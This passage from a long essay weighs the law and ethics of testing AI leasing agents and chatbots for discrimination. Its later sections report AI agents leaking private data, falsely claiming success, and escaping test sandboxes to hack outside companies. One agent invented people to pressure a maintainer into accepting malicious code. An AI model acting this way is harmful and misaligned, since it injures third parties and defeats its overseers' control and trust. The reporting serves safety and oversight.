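If Breyer's ruling survives, it will protect testers from paying for the effects of accurate criticism, but it will protect them less against claims for direct costs. If forty testers booked tours and never came, the landlord could reasonably ask for the wages of the staff who waited for them. The ruling also applied California law, which lets defendants get suits over public criticism dismissed early and recover their legal fees. Not every state has such a law, and X's suit against Media Matters in Texas shows how expensive a long case can be even before trial.

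A banned tester usually has no such defense. In a talk titled *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Shayne Longpre says that researchers are afraid of losing their accounts, and that this has happened at many companies. The damage from a ban depends on how many businesses use the same supplier. A landlord can throw a tester out of his own office but not his competitors', while a supplier that answers renters for hundreds of landlords could block a fair housing group's accounts and phone numbers at all of them.

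### Whether the Constitution protects testing

A note in the *Columbia Law Review*, *Testing the Limits of the First Amendment*, argues that online civil rights testing is protected speech. It was a response to the *Sandvig* case before Bates's final ruling. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The First Amendment protects many false statements, unless they cause some further harm.
2. It can also protect conduct that people need to engage in before they can speak, such as gathering information.
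3. A tester makes a false statement about who she is in order to gather information about discrimination, much as an undercover journalist does.
4. So the government violates the First Amendment if it punishes her for testing.

In one of the note's examples, researchers created 20 Airbnb profiles that differed only in the user's name and sent requests to about 6,400 hosts. Hosts were 16 percent less likely to accept guests with Black-sounding names. The researchers had to make false statements about who they were, because they could not have isolated the effect of the name using only their own names.

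The third step is stronger for a paired test than for a prompt that tricks an agent into revealing a tenant's file, because the lie in that prompt could harm someone. The main difficulty is in the fourth step, because the First Amendment restrains the government, while the tester is more likely to face a company. The note assumes, surely correctly, that a prosecution would count as government action. It adds that the Supreme Court has also treated a damages award in a private libel suit as government action.

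A company could reply by citing *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), in which the Supreme Court let a man sue two newspapers that had promised to keep his name secret and then published it. The company would say that a tester who clicked "I agree" took on a duty voluntarily, as the newspapers had. She could answer that the newspapers made a specific promise to one man, while she accepted terms that nobody could negotiate and few people read. The distinction is fair, but a court might not accept it. Even if she won, the First Amendment wouldn't require a private company to keep her account open.

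The note favors constitutional protection for testers over an exemption from Congress, because constitutional protection is more lasting. Bates allowed the free speech claim over fake accounts to proceed in 2018, but in 2020 he avoided deciding it by holding that the research was legal anyway. Testers therefore have a plausible constitutional argument but no ruling to rely on, and a narrower statute has helped them more so far.

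### What companies fear

Companies have good reasons to limit access. Websites have to remove false accounts because swindlers use them as well as testers. An AI leasing agent may be able to open tenants' files. A tester who tries to trick it into giving her a tenant's new address may send the same message that a violent former husband would send. The company can't tell the sender's motive from the message, and if it excused everyone who claimed to be a researcher, attackers would make that claim too.

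A tester can make her claim more believable by preparing evidence beforehand, for example by publishing a hash of her scripts and stopping rule so she can later show that she was following a plan. But the company can't know this while the messages are arriving, so it would be reasonable to block her until it found out.

This argument is much weaker against matched tests. A renter who asks for a Friday tour gets only what the landlord would give any stranger. Two hundred such messages may be a nuisance, but they don't threaten anyone's privacy, and the company can limit how fast they arrive. A company that bans them under a rule against false names is mainly protecting itself from the findings.

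### Safe harbors

A company can remove much of the uncertainty by offering testers a safe harbor in advance. In 2024 Longpre and his co-authors proposed one for AI research, under which companies would protect researchers from lawsuits and from losing their accounts. According to a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, more than 350 people signed an open letter in support, and none of the seven leading developers that Longpre's team examined offered comprehensive protection.

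One problem was who decides what counts as good faith. *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* reported that Meta and Anthropic at the time reserved "final and sole discretion" over the question. A safe harbor on those terms gives little protection to a tester whose findings embarrass the company. OpenAI widened its safe harbor to include research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the paper.

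In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programs for other companies, published the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard promise for those companies to adopt. In it, a company first declares that good-faith AI research is authorized. This matters legally because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes only access that the owner hasn't authorized.

The next clause limits the promise to AI systems that the company owns or controls, and to research "reported to us while this program is active." A fair housing group that took its findings straight to HUD might not qualify. If it reported to the landlord first, he would have time to correct the agent's replies before HUD looked at them.

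The company also agrees to waive, "on a limited basis," any terms of service that would interfere with the research, presumably including a rule against false names. The waiver should remove one reason for closing a tester's account, although many companies reserve the right to close accounts for other reasons or for none. The company promises not to sue or report researchers, even for getting around technical protections.

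Finally, it promises support if someone else takes action against the researcher over authorized work. HackerOne (2026) mentions this in its announcement, but a tester should ask what the support includes, because a letter confirming that she acted in good faith would help her in court but wouldn't cover her legal fees.

In its guidance on safe harbors, HackerOne says that a company shouldn't decide alone whether research was in good faith and can't withdraw protection afterward. Both points are about traditional security research, but they would make sense for AI too. HackerOne adds that adopting a safe harbor doesn't change which of a company's products are open to testing, so a landlord could display the safe harbor badge and still exclude its AI leasing agent from testing.

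Rules for security research can also be a poor fit for discrimination tests. Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop describes it, asks researchers to do only the minimum needed to prove that a flaw exists. One demonstration may be enough for a security flaw, but a group may need hundreds of conversations to show that a leasing agent discriminates. A safe harbor for civil rights testers should allow that many conversations, perhaps by setting a daily limit on messages instead of requiring testers to send as few as possible.

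### How much access a tester needs

Permission can also give a tester access to things an ordinary customer never sees. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, sort this access into three levels. They wrote the framework for RUSI, a British defense and security institute, after workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google supported the project. The table applies their levels to a leasing agent.

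| Access | What the tester sees | What she could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The agent's replies and basic documentation | Whether it treats matched renters differently |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the agent's instructions and the model's written reasoning | Whether the landlord told it to avoid voucher holders |
| White-box | The model's full internal workings and training data | Whether the fault may have come from training |

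Companies worry most about the deeper levels of access. Hurel and colleagues list seven kinds of security risk, including theft of the model, tampering with it, and access that continues after the test should have ended. They recommend familiar precautions, such as giving evaluators only the access they need and setting a date for it to end.

The framework covers closed, general-purpose models, not models built for narrow uses, so it doesn't settle what a leasing company should disclose. It does help separate two requests that companies tend to treat alike. A group that wants a model's training data should expect conditions, because the data is valuable. But when a group writes to a leasing agent as a renter would, it uses black-box access that the landlord already gives everyone, and most of the seven risks hardly arise.

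However, Hurel and colleagues cite research by Stephen Casper and others, who argue that testers with only black-box access may misidentify why a system responds as it does. A fair housing group could show that an agent offers Black renters fewer tours and still blame the wrong company.

### When several companies run one agent

A landlord's leasing agent may come from one company, run on another company's model, and connect to a calendar and a tenant-screening service that belong to two more. If the landlord adopts HackerOne's safe harbor, it covers only what the landlord owns or controls, so the landlord can't promise a tester that the four companies won't sue.

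The model developer's terms hardly matter for ordinary inquiries. The landlord invited the public to write to his AI agent, and a tester who does so has normally agreed to nothing with the developer. If the landlord's use of the model breaks the developer's terms, that is between the landlord and the developer.

Adversarial probing, by contrast, requires permission from whoever controls each computer or set of records that the test could reach. Suppose the tester persuades the agent to fetch a stranger's credit report from the screening service. She may have bypassed that company's access controls, and the landlord had no authority to let her do that. The developer's permission wouldn't help either, since the developer doesn't own the reports.

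A tester often can't tell from outside which services those are. The supplier could solve this by offering her a copy of the agent connected to invented tenants and a dummy screening service. She should still check ordinary replies on the live agent, because the copy may behave differently.

A researcher can also risk legal action when the flaw she reports to one company is in another company's system. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, addresses this in its safe harbor. Before sharing details of her report with another affected company, GitHub notifies her and gets that company's commitment not to take legal action against her. It needs her written permission to reveal her name. Landlords and their suppliers could copy this arrangement.

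### The price of an invitation

A reviewer invited by a company can evidently still tell it that its evidence isn't good enough. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. It gave the AI evaluation group METR nonpublic material and asked for a review. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

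METR also took some care to keep its judgment separate from Anthropic's revisions. It published the original and updated versions of its review, with an appendix on the differences, and promised a further update if Anthropic made other changes that affected METR's opinion (METR, 2026).

The drawback of this kind of access is that METR relied partly on nonpublic material, some of it from an earlier review, and readers can't check whether METR interpreted it correctly.

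Reviewers can reduce this problem by saying whether the missing material matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment about which redactions matter.

An invited reviewer also depends on being invited again. METR's criticism suggests that this dependence didn't silence it, but a smaller auditor with one large client might be more cautious. A landlord who knows when an auditor is coming can also make sure the agent behaves well during the audit.

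A fair housing group should therefore send its matched inquiries first, without asking permission. If it finds a gap in treatment, it can then ask the landlord and the developer for the agent's instructions and records of the agent's real conversations, and accept reasonable limits on using them. If they refuse, the group may have enough evidence to sue and ask a judge to order them to hand over the records, as OpenAI had to do in its dispute with the Times.

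The group should get permission before adversarial probing, at least when the test could expose real tenants' information. A safe harbor works better here than an individual invitation because the company gives everyone permission in advance, so it doesn't learn who will test the agent or when.

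## Deception and harm in testing

Even when testers don't need anyone's permission, they lie about who they are and take up a leasing clerk's time without his consent, and in most tests the clerk has done nothing wrong.

### Lying to a landlord

Fair housing groups have a reasonably good defense for deceiving landlords. They can't learn how a landlord treats strangers by asking him, a tester's visit is a small burden on him, and he already has a legal duty to treat people who ask about his apartments equally.

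American courts have mostly accepted this deception. In *Richardson v. Howard* (1983), which Freiberg and Squires quote, a federal appeals court regretted that testers have to mislead landlords but called it "a relatively small price to pay to defeat racial discrimination." The court added that testers help unbiased landlords by quickly disproving false accusations. That is true of landlords whom a renter has accused, but a test only interrupts those whom researchers picked at random from advertisements.

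The economists Riach and Rich (2004), in *Deceptive Field Experiments of Discrimination*, also defend deception in testing by pointing to the general lack of honesty in the marketplace. This is their weakest argument, because other people's dishonesty doesn't justify lying to an honest clerk. Their arguments about the harm that discrimination causes and the accuracy of matched tests are stronger.

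Testing can also take up a lot of someone's time. In one New York investigation that Freiberg and Squires describe, a Black couple and a white couple had dozens of contacts with the same real estate agent over two months. The agent presumably hoped for a commission from both. The test produced evidence that two housing cooperatives were keeping Black buyers out by demanding references from existing residents. A single visit would have missed this. A group can justify taking that much of an agent's time when it has a specific suspicion, but hardly for a random sample.

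By advertising an apartment, the landlord accepts that strangers will ask about it and that most won't rent it. He hasn't agreed to take part in research, and his duty doesn't amount to consent. Testers' best defense is that they ask him only for what he already offers everyone.

Critics also worry that deception damages trust. A post on the World Bank's *Development Impact* blog notes that people deceived in one experiment are less likely to return for another, and that those who do return behave differently. The post calls this problem even more important in field experiments, where researchers may deceive clinics or charities that they will need again. Suspicion has some advantages with landlords, since a landlord who thinks any caller might be a tester has a reason to treat all callers fairly. But he might also stop answering strangers' emails and rent only to friends of his tenants.

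Researchers can sometimes use less deception. Landgrave (2021) points out that studies of public officials have typically misled the officials about who is writing, what the writer is doing and why, and have also created unnecessary work for them. He tried a less deceptive design with the offices of American state legislators. A fair housing group could likewise avoid deception by asking real voucher holders to save their conversations with leasing agents. This method would not provide a matched comparison, though, so it works better for finding a blanket refusal than for measuring a gap between Black and white renters.

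### Ethics boards

University ethics boards review research on people. Under current ethics codes, researchers may deceive participants only if no honest method is feasible, and they must explain the deception afterward and let participants withdraw their data, according to *On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research*. US federal rules let a board waive consent for a study that poses minimal risk and couldn't practicably be done without the waiver.

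Giving subjects the right to withdraw would bias discrimination research, because landlords who had treated the Black tester worse would be the most likely to withdraw, and the researchers would then find less discrimination than there was. Eva Zschirnt observes that published studies using fictitious applications give ethics relatively little attention, although the internet now lets researchers send many more applications.

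A review board may also overlook the people affected by a study because it classifies the study as research on businesses. In 2021, researchers at Princeton and Radboud universities emailed websites under invented names to ask how they handled requests for personal data. Some owners of small websites took the emails for legal threats and worried about hiring lawyers. The researchers stopped the study and apologized. Princeton's board had decided beforehand that the study was not research on human subjects. A board could easily make the same mistake about a study of an AI leasing agent, since the researchers would be writing to software and their plan would not mention the clerk behind it.

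Enforcement tests usually don't go before an ethics board, because they aren't research. A landlord whom the testing group accuses will learn about the test from the complaint, but one who passes may never hear of it. The group could send landlords who pass a short note when the project ends, which would cost almost nothing and let them remove the false inquiries from their records.

### Strain on testers

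Carla Herbig's testimony and the anger of many testers in the 1989 national study show that encountering discrimination is distressing, but not how common the distress is or how long it lasts.

Riach and Rich worry more about deceiving testers than about deceiving landlords. They warn that deceiving testers may harm them and violates the ethical standards of psychologists and sociologists. Hiding the purpose of a test produces better evidence, but a Black tester who thinks she is studying how rental agents market apartments hasn't agreed to let someone turn her away because of her race.

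A coordinator can tell testers most of the truth without spoiling the test. When she recruits them, she can explain that some assignments are meant to detect discrimination and that they may experience it, but not tell them which landlords she suspects. She should also let them quit without losing pay, and talk to them after a bad visit.

Testing an AI agent with invented renters spares testers from being turned away in person. Someone still has to read the replies, and hundreds of them may be unpleasant if the group is testing for abuse. If the group needs a plaintiff, Black testers still have to write to the agent themselves until it gives one of them false information.

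### Four parties to a test of software

Harm to the agent itself is the smallest ethical problem in testing. People disagree about whether AI systems could have interests, but even if a leasing agent does, answering a question about a two-bedroom apartment is its ordinary work. The practical risk of a false inquiry matters more, because an agent that remembers conversations may use a tester's invented story when it answers a real renter.

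A tester who sends an AI agent a false inquiry is really deceiving its deployer. One extra message does the deployer little harm, but several hundred could convince a landlord who uses an agent that demand had risen, and he might raise the rent. The testing group should therefore tell him afterward which inquiries were false, even if it is about to sue him.

Leasing staff bear a cost when the agent passes a conversation to them. Suppose the group runs the 752 conversations it needs to tell a 6 percent refusal rate from a 2 percent one. By EliseAI's count, staff step in on 13.3 percent of its agent's conversations:

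752 × 0.133 ≈ 100 conversations

At five minutes each, that is about eight hours of work. If testers also accepted every tour the agent offered and never showed up, staff would wait for about 722 people. The table compares these tests with in-person visits by 23 pairs of testers, using assumed times of 45 minutes for an ordinary visit and 30 minutes for a missed tour.

| Test | Staff time |
|---|---|
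| 46 visits in person | 35 hours |
| 752 conversations, no tours booked | 8 hours |
| 752 conversations, every tour booked and missed | 370 hours |

A large test of an AI rental agent can take up less of a landlord's staff time than a small test of a human agent, provided that testers don't book tours. If the AI agent passes a tester to a clerk, she should record the handover, since the agent may do this more often with Black renters. She should then end the conversation by saying she has found another place. The testing group has no reason to publish the clerk's name.

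Real renters lose the most from false bookings. An office that gives 40 tours a week would be full for 18 weeks if testers left all 722 appointments on its calendar. Testers can avoid nearly all of this harm by asking which times are free instead of booking. If the group must check that the agent makes the bookings it promises, it can accept a few tours on quiet days and cancel within minutes. It can also spread the test over many buildings that use the same agent. With 100 buildings, each would receive seven or eight messages.

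### Agents of Chaos

Adversarial probing can do much more damage than a false booking, so it matters whose agent the testers probe. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues set up their own agents using OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to email, chat and other tools. Each agent had its own email account, persistent memory and the ability to run commands on its machine. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes trying to break them.

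The team describes eleven cases in detail. In many, agents obeyed people who had no authority over them. One agent gave a researcher a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. Another disclosed a Social Security number, a bank account number and medical details. Some agents did damage or wasted resources. Two kept up a conversation for about an hour, and agents started background programs that had no instruction to end. Others were open to impersonation, passed unsafe habits to one another or let outsiders take partial control.

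Several agents also reported success when they had failed. One wrecked its email setup to protect a secret a researcher had told it. It said the secret was gone, but its owner could still see the email on the provider's website. The owner reinstalled the email setup by hand.

The owner's inconvenience was about the worst known harm, because the team had protected other people fairly well. It ran each agent on a separate virtual machine, away from anyone's personal files. The leaked bank details belonged to Daniel Varga, an invented designer whose life story an AI had written. The agents' owners knew about the experiment.

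But the protection wasn't complete. One agent gave away its owner's real private email address. The agent that had wrecked its email setup posted about the incident on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and somebody else's agent then put that agent on an "arrests" list for stealing credentials. An agent could as easily have accused a person.

Shapira and colleagues didn't try to estimate how often such failures occur, and they ignored OpenClaw's security advice not to let strangers talk to an agent directly. Their results are therefore good evidence that these failures can happen, but not that a leasing agent with fewer powers would fail in the same way. For a fair housing group, the setup is more useful than the results. A tester can run an agent on her own machine and see whether it leaks an invented tenant's file, without exposing a real tenant.

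### Agents that reached beyond their tests

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, disclosed that AI agents had attacked outsiders during tests. The developers or their invited partners, not outside auditors, were measuring how well the models could hack, and had turned off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have.

OpenAI's agents were supposed to break into practice software without using the internet. They found previously unknown security flaws, got online and looked for the answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran commands on dozens of its servers, took full control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. They also gained administrator access to one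 of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI (2026) had reported in July that the agents got into four accounts on four other services. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

OpenAI missed an early warning. A team had seen an agent reach the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in July didn't know what that meant. The company has since isolated its test machines more strictly and now requires monitoring of its most capable models' written reasoning when they use tools in training or tests. It expects staff to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

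The news led Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that the company's Claude models had broken into three organizations. The prompts had described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. In one test, Claude attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. In another, it published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to get further into a security company's infrastructure.

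Anthropic found only six such runs among 141,006, about one in 23,500, so even a rare failure can hurt several outsiders if a company runs enough tests. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that one of its models had also broken into a real website during one of Irregular's tests.

In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, in which a model took over a third party's machine and read one person's private information. It also reported that, at the company with the matching name, Claude had downloaded user records in bulk and deleted a user's account. Anthropic corrected its July explanation, which had mainly blamed the setup because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It now thinks the models were too ready to believe this and reckless in pursuing the task.

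AISI had connected its agents to the internet so that they could download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, they took a total of 19 actions outside the test, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The most serious was an attempt to slip malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer, a real person, to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but admits that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind, and is adding monitoring and tighter limits on internet access during tests.

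Outside experts interpret these events differently. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research company Apollo Research, is more worried, because agents from several developers used methods that nobody had authorized. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's cyber security agency, thinks the common failure was that nobody was watching the tests. Martin's explanation is the most useful for testers, who can't change how a model was trained but can watch what it does.

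Human testing never carried this risk, because a landlord who can't answer a tester's question doesn't break into someone else's property to find the answer. Asking an agent an ordinary question about a tour is also unlikely to lead to a break-in, because the task is easy and the agent has its usual safeguards. The danger grows if a tester gives somebody else's agent a very hard task. She can't see which systems the agent can reach, and she can't stop it.

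A fair housing group could also cause such an incident with its own software. Suppose it tells an AI program to get tour offers from 400 landlords, and some of their websites require a verified phone number. A capable program might use a stranger's number or invent a supervisor to pressure a clerk. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company now asks evaluators who test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to block internet access by default, check that the task is possible, state the limits as instructions, and monitor every run live. A fair housing group's program rarely needs to do more than send messages, so the group can block everything else.

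The program should also be able to give up. The model in Anthropic's January incident had accidentally made its task impossible and tried to quit eight times, but the command didn't work. In a replay of one of the other incidents, Anthropic told the model how to end a broken task without penalty. It quit every time within four turns of learning that its target was down.

### Posing as a child

Some of the most serious complaints about chatbots concern children. A tester can't ethically send a distressed child to try one, so adults pose as children. In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the nonprofit that X had sued, published a test of ChatGPT in which its researchers posed as 13-year-olds, then repeated their questions on a larger scale and rated more than half of 1,200 replies dangerous.

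An adult tester can tell a chatbot that she is 13 and wants to hurt herself, and see how it answers. If she sends the same message but says she is 25, she can also learn whether the stated age changes the answer. The test is less informative about real children, who may write differently from adults imitating them. Some companies estimate a user's age from her behavior instead of relying on the birthday she enters. If the software correctly classifies the tester as an adult, she may wrongly report that it fails to protect children.

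A test message that appears to come from a child in distress may also draw in people who believe it. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced alerts for parents who link their accounts to a teenager's. If its software detects possible self-harm, trained staff review the conversation and may notify the parents. The company also said it might contact the authorities if a life seemed to be in danger and it couldn't reach a parent. Other companies may report the fictional child to a child protection hotline or ask the police to check on them.

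False alarms can harm real children by taking up time that reviewers could have spent reading their messages. If each of 752 conversations took a reviewer ten minutes, the test would take about 125 hours of review. A group rarely needs that many conversations. A few may be enough, because some failures are serious even if they appear only once, such as a false claim to hold a medical license or instructions for self-harm sent to a 13-year-old.

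The tester should link the invented child to a parent account that her group controls, so that any alert goes to the group. She should never give a real address or a stranger's phone number, and she should stop before claiming to be in immediate danger. If a reviewer or a police officer contacts her, she has to stop pretending immediately, even if this ruins the test. She needs the company's agreement to test whether the emergency alerts themselves work, because only the company can warn its reviewers and keep a false alarm from reaching the police.

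## When testing becomes extraction

Civil rights enforcement in the United States normally involves money. A landlord who loses a housing discrimination case may have to pay the renter he turned away, the tester he lied to and the lawyers who proved the case. Testing becomes extraction when those payments are the purpose of the test, rather than a by-product of a test the testing group had good reason to run anyway. A tester can also extract things other than money, such as protected material that turns up in the transcripts or the unpaid work of people whose bad experiences supply the evidence.

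One way to recognize extraction is to ask whether the testing group would accept a landlord's offer to fix his AI leasing agent right away, compensate the renters it harmed and cover the cost of the test. A group that wants renters treated fairly has little reason to refuse. If the group would rather take $15,000 and leave the agent as it is, it is using the renters' mistreatment to raise money for itself.

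### Serial disability-access lawsuits

Critics most often accuse testers of extraction in cases under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990. Title III forbids businesses that serve the public from discriminating against disabled people, and a 2010 regulation requires hotels to describe their accessible rooms in enough detail for guests to judge whether a room meets their needs. *Standing at the Crossroads* (Tedisco, 2025) describes the "self-appointed" testers who often enforce these rules without any organization behind them. Some visit businesses to look for missing ramps, while others search hotel websites from home, as Deborah Laufer did.

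A private plaintiff who wins under Title III gets a court order to fix the problem and her lawyers' fees, but no damages. Under a 2001 Supreme Court decision, *Buckhannon*, she generally can't collect the fees if the business fixes the problem voluntarily before a judge rules. A lawyer who warns a hotel about its website may therefore earn nothing if the hotel then fixes it, so he does better by suing without warning and settling quickly.

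Some states add damages. In California, a violation of the ADA also violates the state's Unruh Civil Rights Act, which provides at least $4,000 in damages per offense even if the business has since fixed the problem. Most settlements are private, so typical amounts are hard to establish. In 2022 the district attorneys of San Francisco and Los Angeles accused the law firm Potter Handy of pressing small businesses to pay roughly $10,000 to $20,000 each, often on false claims. State courts threw out the prosecutors' suit because California law protects most of what lawyers write in court filings, so the accusation never went to trial.

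Businesses settle because fighting usually costs more. Suppose a restaurant would spend $30,000 on its defense and, if it lost, another $24,000 on damages and the plaintiff's lawyers. If it has a 10 percent chance of losing, the average cost of going to court is:

$30,000 + 0.10 × $24,000 = $32,400

If the restaurant has a 90 percent chance of losing, its average cost is $51,600. A $15,000 settlement is cheaper in both cases, so the restaurant's decision to settle is very weak evidence of whether it broke the law.

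Tedisco defends these testers by arguing that hardly anyone else would enforce the law. The Justice Department has many other duties. A disabled traveler who finds a hotel's website useless can't win damages, and a court order would arrive long after her trip. Tedisco cites the legal scholar Elizabeth Emens, who argues that without significant government enforcement, relying on a small number of expert plaintiffs and lawyers is probably the best way to enforce Title III. This is a good answer to people who treat the number of suits as proof of abuse, because someone who files 300 suits may simply have found 300 violations.

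But the defense assumes that the suits improve access, and there is little evidence that they do. A private settlement may not require a repair, and often nobody checks afterward. Tedisco cites a 2020 survey, done ten years after the regulation, in which 99 percent of hotels had accessible bedrooms but didn't describe them in enough detail. This is weak evidence that the suits failed, because the survey was international and US law doesn't cover hotels abroad. A better study would compare the websites of hotels that testers had sued with those of similar hotels that they hadn't, a year after the suits. It would cost little, since the researchers wouldn't have to visit the hotels.

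Tedisco discusses four ways to limit abusive suits without barring testers from court:

- **Notice and a chance to repair.** A plaintiff would have to warn the business and wait before suing. The US House of Representatives passed a bill like this in 2018, but the Senate didn't. The drawback is that a business could ignore the law until a letter arrived.
- **Court approval of settlements.** A judge could refuse to approve a deal that pays the lawyers and leaves the entrance inaccessible.
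- **Weaker incentives in state law.** California charges frequent filers of some access claims an extra $1,000 in its own courts. Many then went to federal court instead, where some judges have declined to hear the state-law part of their cases.
- **Professional sanctions.** Courts and bar associations can punish lawyers who lie, but this doesn't help against truthful suits over trivial faults.

Court approval seems the most useful of these for tests of AI agents, because a court can check whether a settlement includes a repair as well as money. The Harbor Group settlement would have passed easily, since it required new replies about vouchers and two years of reports. Notice is less suitable on its own. A waiting period is reasonable because a developer can correct software within days, but the developer may correct only the replies that the tester complained about.

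### Privacy suits over website chats

Since about 2022, plaintiffs have brought similar suits over chatbots on company websites. They sue under the California Invasion of Privacy Act, a 1967 law against wiretapping that lets people seek $5,000 per violation without proving financial loss. They argue that an outside supplier that runs the chat is secretly listening to a conversation between the customer and the company. Many AI leasing agents also come from outside suppliers.

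Some of the plaintiffs call themselves testers. Arisha Byars, who described herself as a tester and a possible customer, sued several companies over their chats. In February 2023 a federal judge in California let her suit against the tire company Goodyear go ahead. Later that month another judge, Jesus Bernal, dismissed her nearly identical suit against the clothing chain Hot Topic and criticized her lawyers for filing copied complaints.

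In January 2025 a third California judge dismissed a tester's suit against Autotrader over tracking on its website. The tester had gone there looking for privacy violations, so she could hardly say that she had expected privacy. This is a greater problem for privacy testers than for housing testers. Sylvia Coleman, a housing tester, had a right to the truth from Havens Realty whatever she expected to hear, but a privacy claim is much weaker if the person expected to be monitored.

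Higher courts have also made these cases harder to bring. In *Popa v. Microsoft* (2025), a federal appeals court ruled that a woman had suffered no concrete injury when software recorded her clicks and mouse movements on a pet supply website. The ruling limits suits in federal court but doesn't necessarily prevent them in state court. In October 2025, another federal judge, Vince Chhabria, called the wording of the 1967 law "a total mess" and urged California's legislature to rewrite it for the internet.

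The privacy concern behind the suits can still be real. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), people who had called companies such as Verizon complained that Google's AI listened in. Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed because Google could allegedly use the calls for its own purposes, including improving its AI models. A renter who tells a leasing agent about her income or her divorce might reasonably object to the same thing.

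A program makes it much easier to turn such a law into a business. If it opened chats on 2,000 websites and 5 percent of the companies paid $5,000 each to avoid a lawsuit, its owner would collect $500,000. Those payments would do nothing for renters' privacy if the chats stayed the same. A tester who wanted to protect renters could instead ask the companies to add a clear notice and limit what the supplier may do with the messages.

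### What a transcript can contain

A tester who proves that an AI agent leaks tenants' data will end up with some of that data. That is a by-product of the test, but only up to the amount needed for proof. One tenant's address may be enough, and a tester who collects 500 has mostly created a second place from which the addresses can leak.

Copyrighted text raises a similar problem. The New York Times extracted its own articles from ChatGPT, so it took no one else's work. But a researcher who extracts someone else's novel to show that a model memorized it ends up with an unauthorized copy. She can usually show memorization with a few passages and a count of how many words matched.

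Someone may also use transcripts to train a rival model, a technique called distillation. In 2023, Stanford researchers trained a model called Alpaca to follow instructions using 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model, and the data cost them less than $500. Later that year, Meta researchers showed with a model called LIMA that about 1,000 carefully chosen examples could teach a model much of a good assistant's style. The 752 conversations in a test for a small gap in refusals are not far short of that number, but a rival would learn little from them because they repeat a few questions about apartments with the names changed. A tester who puts thousands of varied questions to an agent, saves its best answers and never compares how it treats different users is much more likely to be collecting training data.

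The following rules would let testers keep their proof and take little else.

**The group should send no more messages than it needs to support its claim.** In a matched test, its stopping rule already sets that number. When the group tests for leaks, it should stop as soon as it receives a real person's record, tell the landlord promptly and use invented tenants for any further attempts.

The group should publish redacted excerpts and leave the full transcripts with a lawyer or another custodian who logs everyone who opens them. It can't just delete sensitive material, because US courts can punish a party that destroys evidence relevant to an expected lawsuit. Federal rules require parties to remove most of a Social Security number from court filings. The group can ask the judge to seal other private details, but judges sometimes refuse because the public has a right to see court documents.

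**The group should not reuse the transcripts commercially.** It should promise not to sell them, train a product on them or show them privately to the landlord's competitors. The promise should also bind any contractor that helped run the test. It should still allow newspapers to quote the transcripts, even though newspapers are businesses, because one purpose of a test is to inform the public.

A developer could also misuse these rules by calling any large test "data theft" to discredit its findings. A plan published in advance would help the testing group answer the accusation.

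### The work of people who were turned away

Testers depend on work by people who aren't testers. Elizabeth Richardson's complaint about her voucher led to the case against Harbor Group, and voucher holders who save their conversations for a fair housing group give it evidence it couldn't produce itself. Tedisco quotes an article on inaccessible hotels that mentions "funerals... missed, showers withheld, and physical pain endured." Accounts like these make serial lawsuits seem worthwhile, but the travelers who give them usually get nothing from a settlement.

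A fair housing group can use a renter's experience without taking advantage of her. A renter who complains to the group usually wants help, and the evidence she supplies is a by-product of getting it. This becomes extraction if the group uses her story to win a grant or a settlement while her own rental application makes no progress. She should know beforehand how the group will use her story, be able to refuse without losing its help, and have her own claim for compensation kept separate from the group's.

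The group should also pay people for substantial work. If 40 renters each spend three hours collecting and explaining their messages, paying them $20 an hour would cost $2,400. The rate should be the same whether or not the messages reveal discrimination, so that renters have no financial reason to exaggerate. If a renter might testify, the group should get legal advice before paying her, because American lawyers may generally compensate a witness for her time but not for what she says.

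### HUD's Fair Housing Initiatives Program

The US government pays for much private housing testing through HUD's Fair Housing Initiatives Program. Congress approved it as a $3 million pilot in 1987 and made it permanent in 1992. Part of the program funds public education and new fair housing groups, but the largest part, the Private Enforcement Initiative, pays experienced groups to investigate complaints and run tests. Lawyers for several of the groups said HUD typically awarded more than 100 grants of $75,000 to $425,000 (Raymond, 2026, *US judge blocks Trump overhaul of funding for fair housing groups*).

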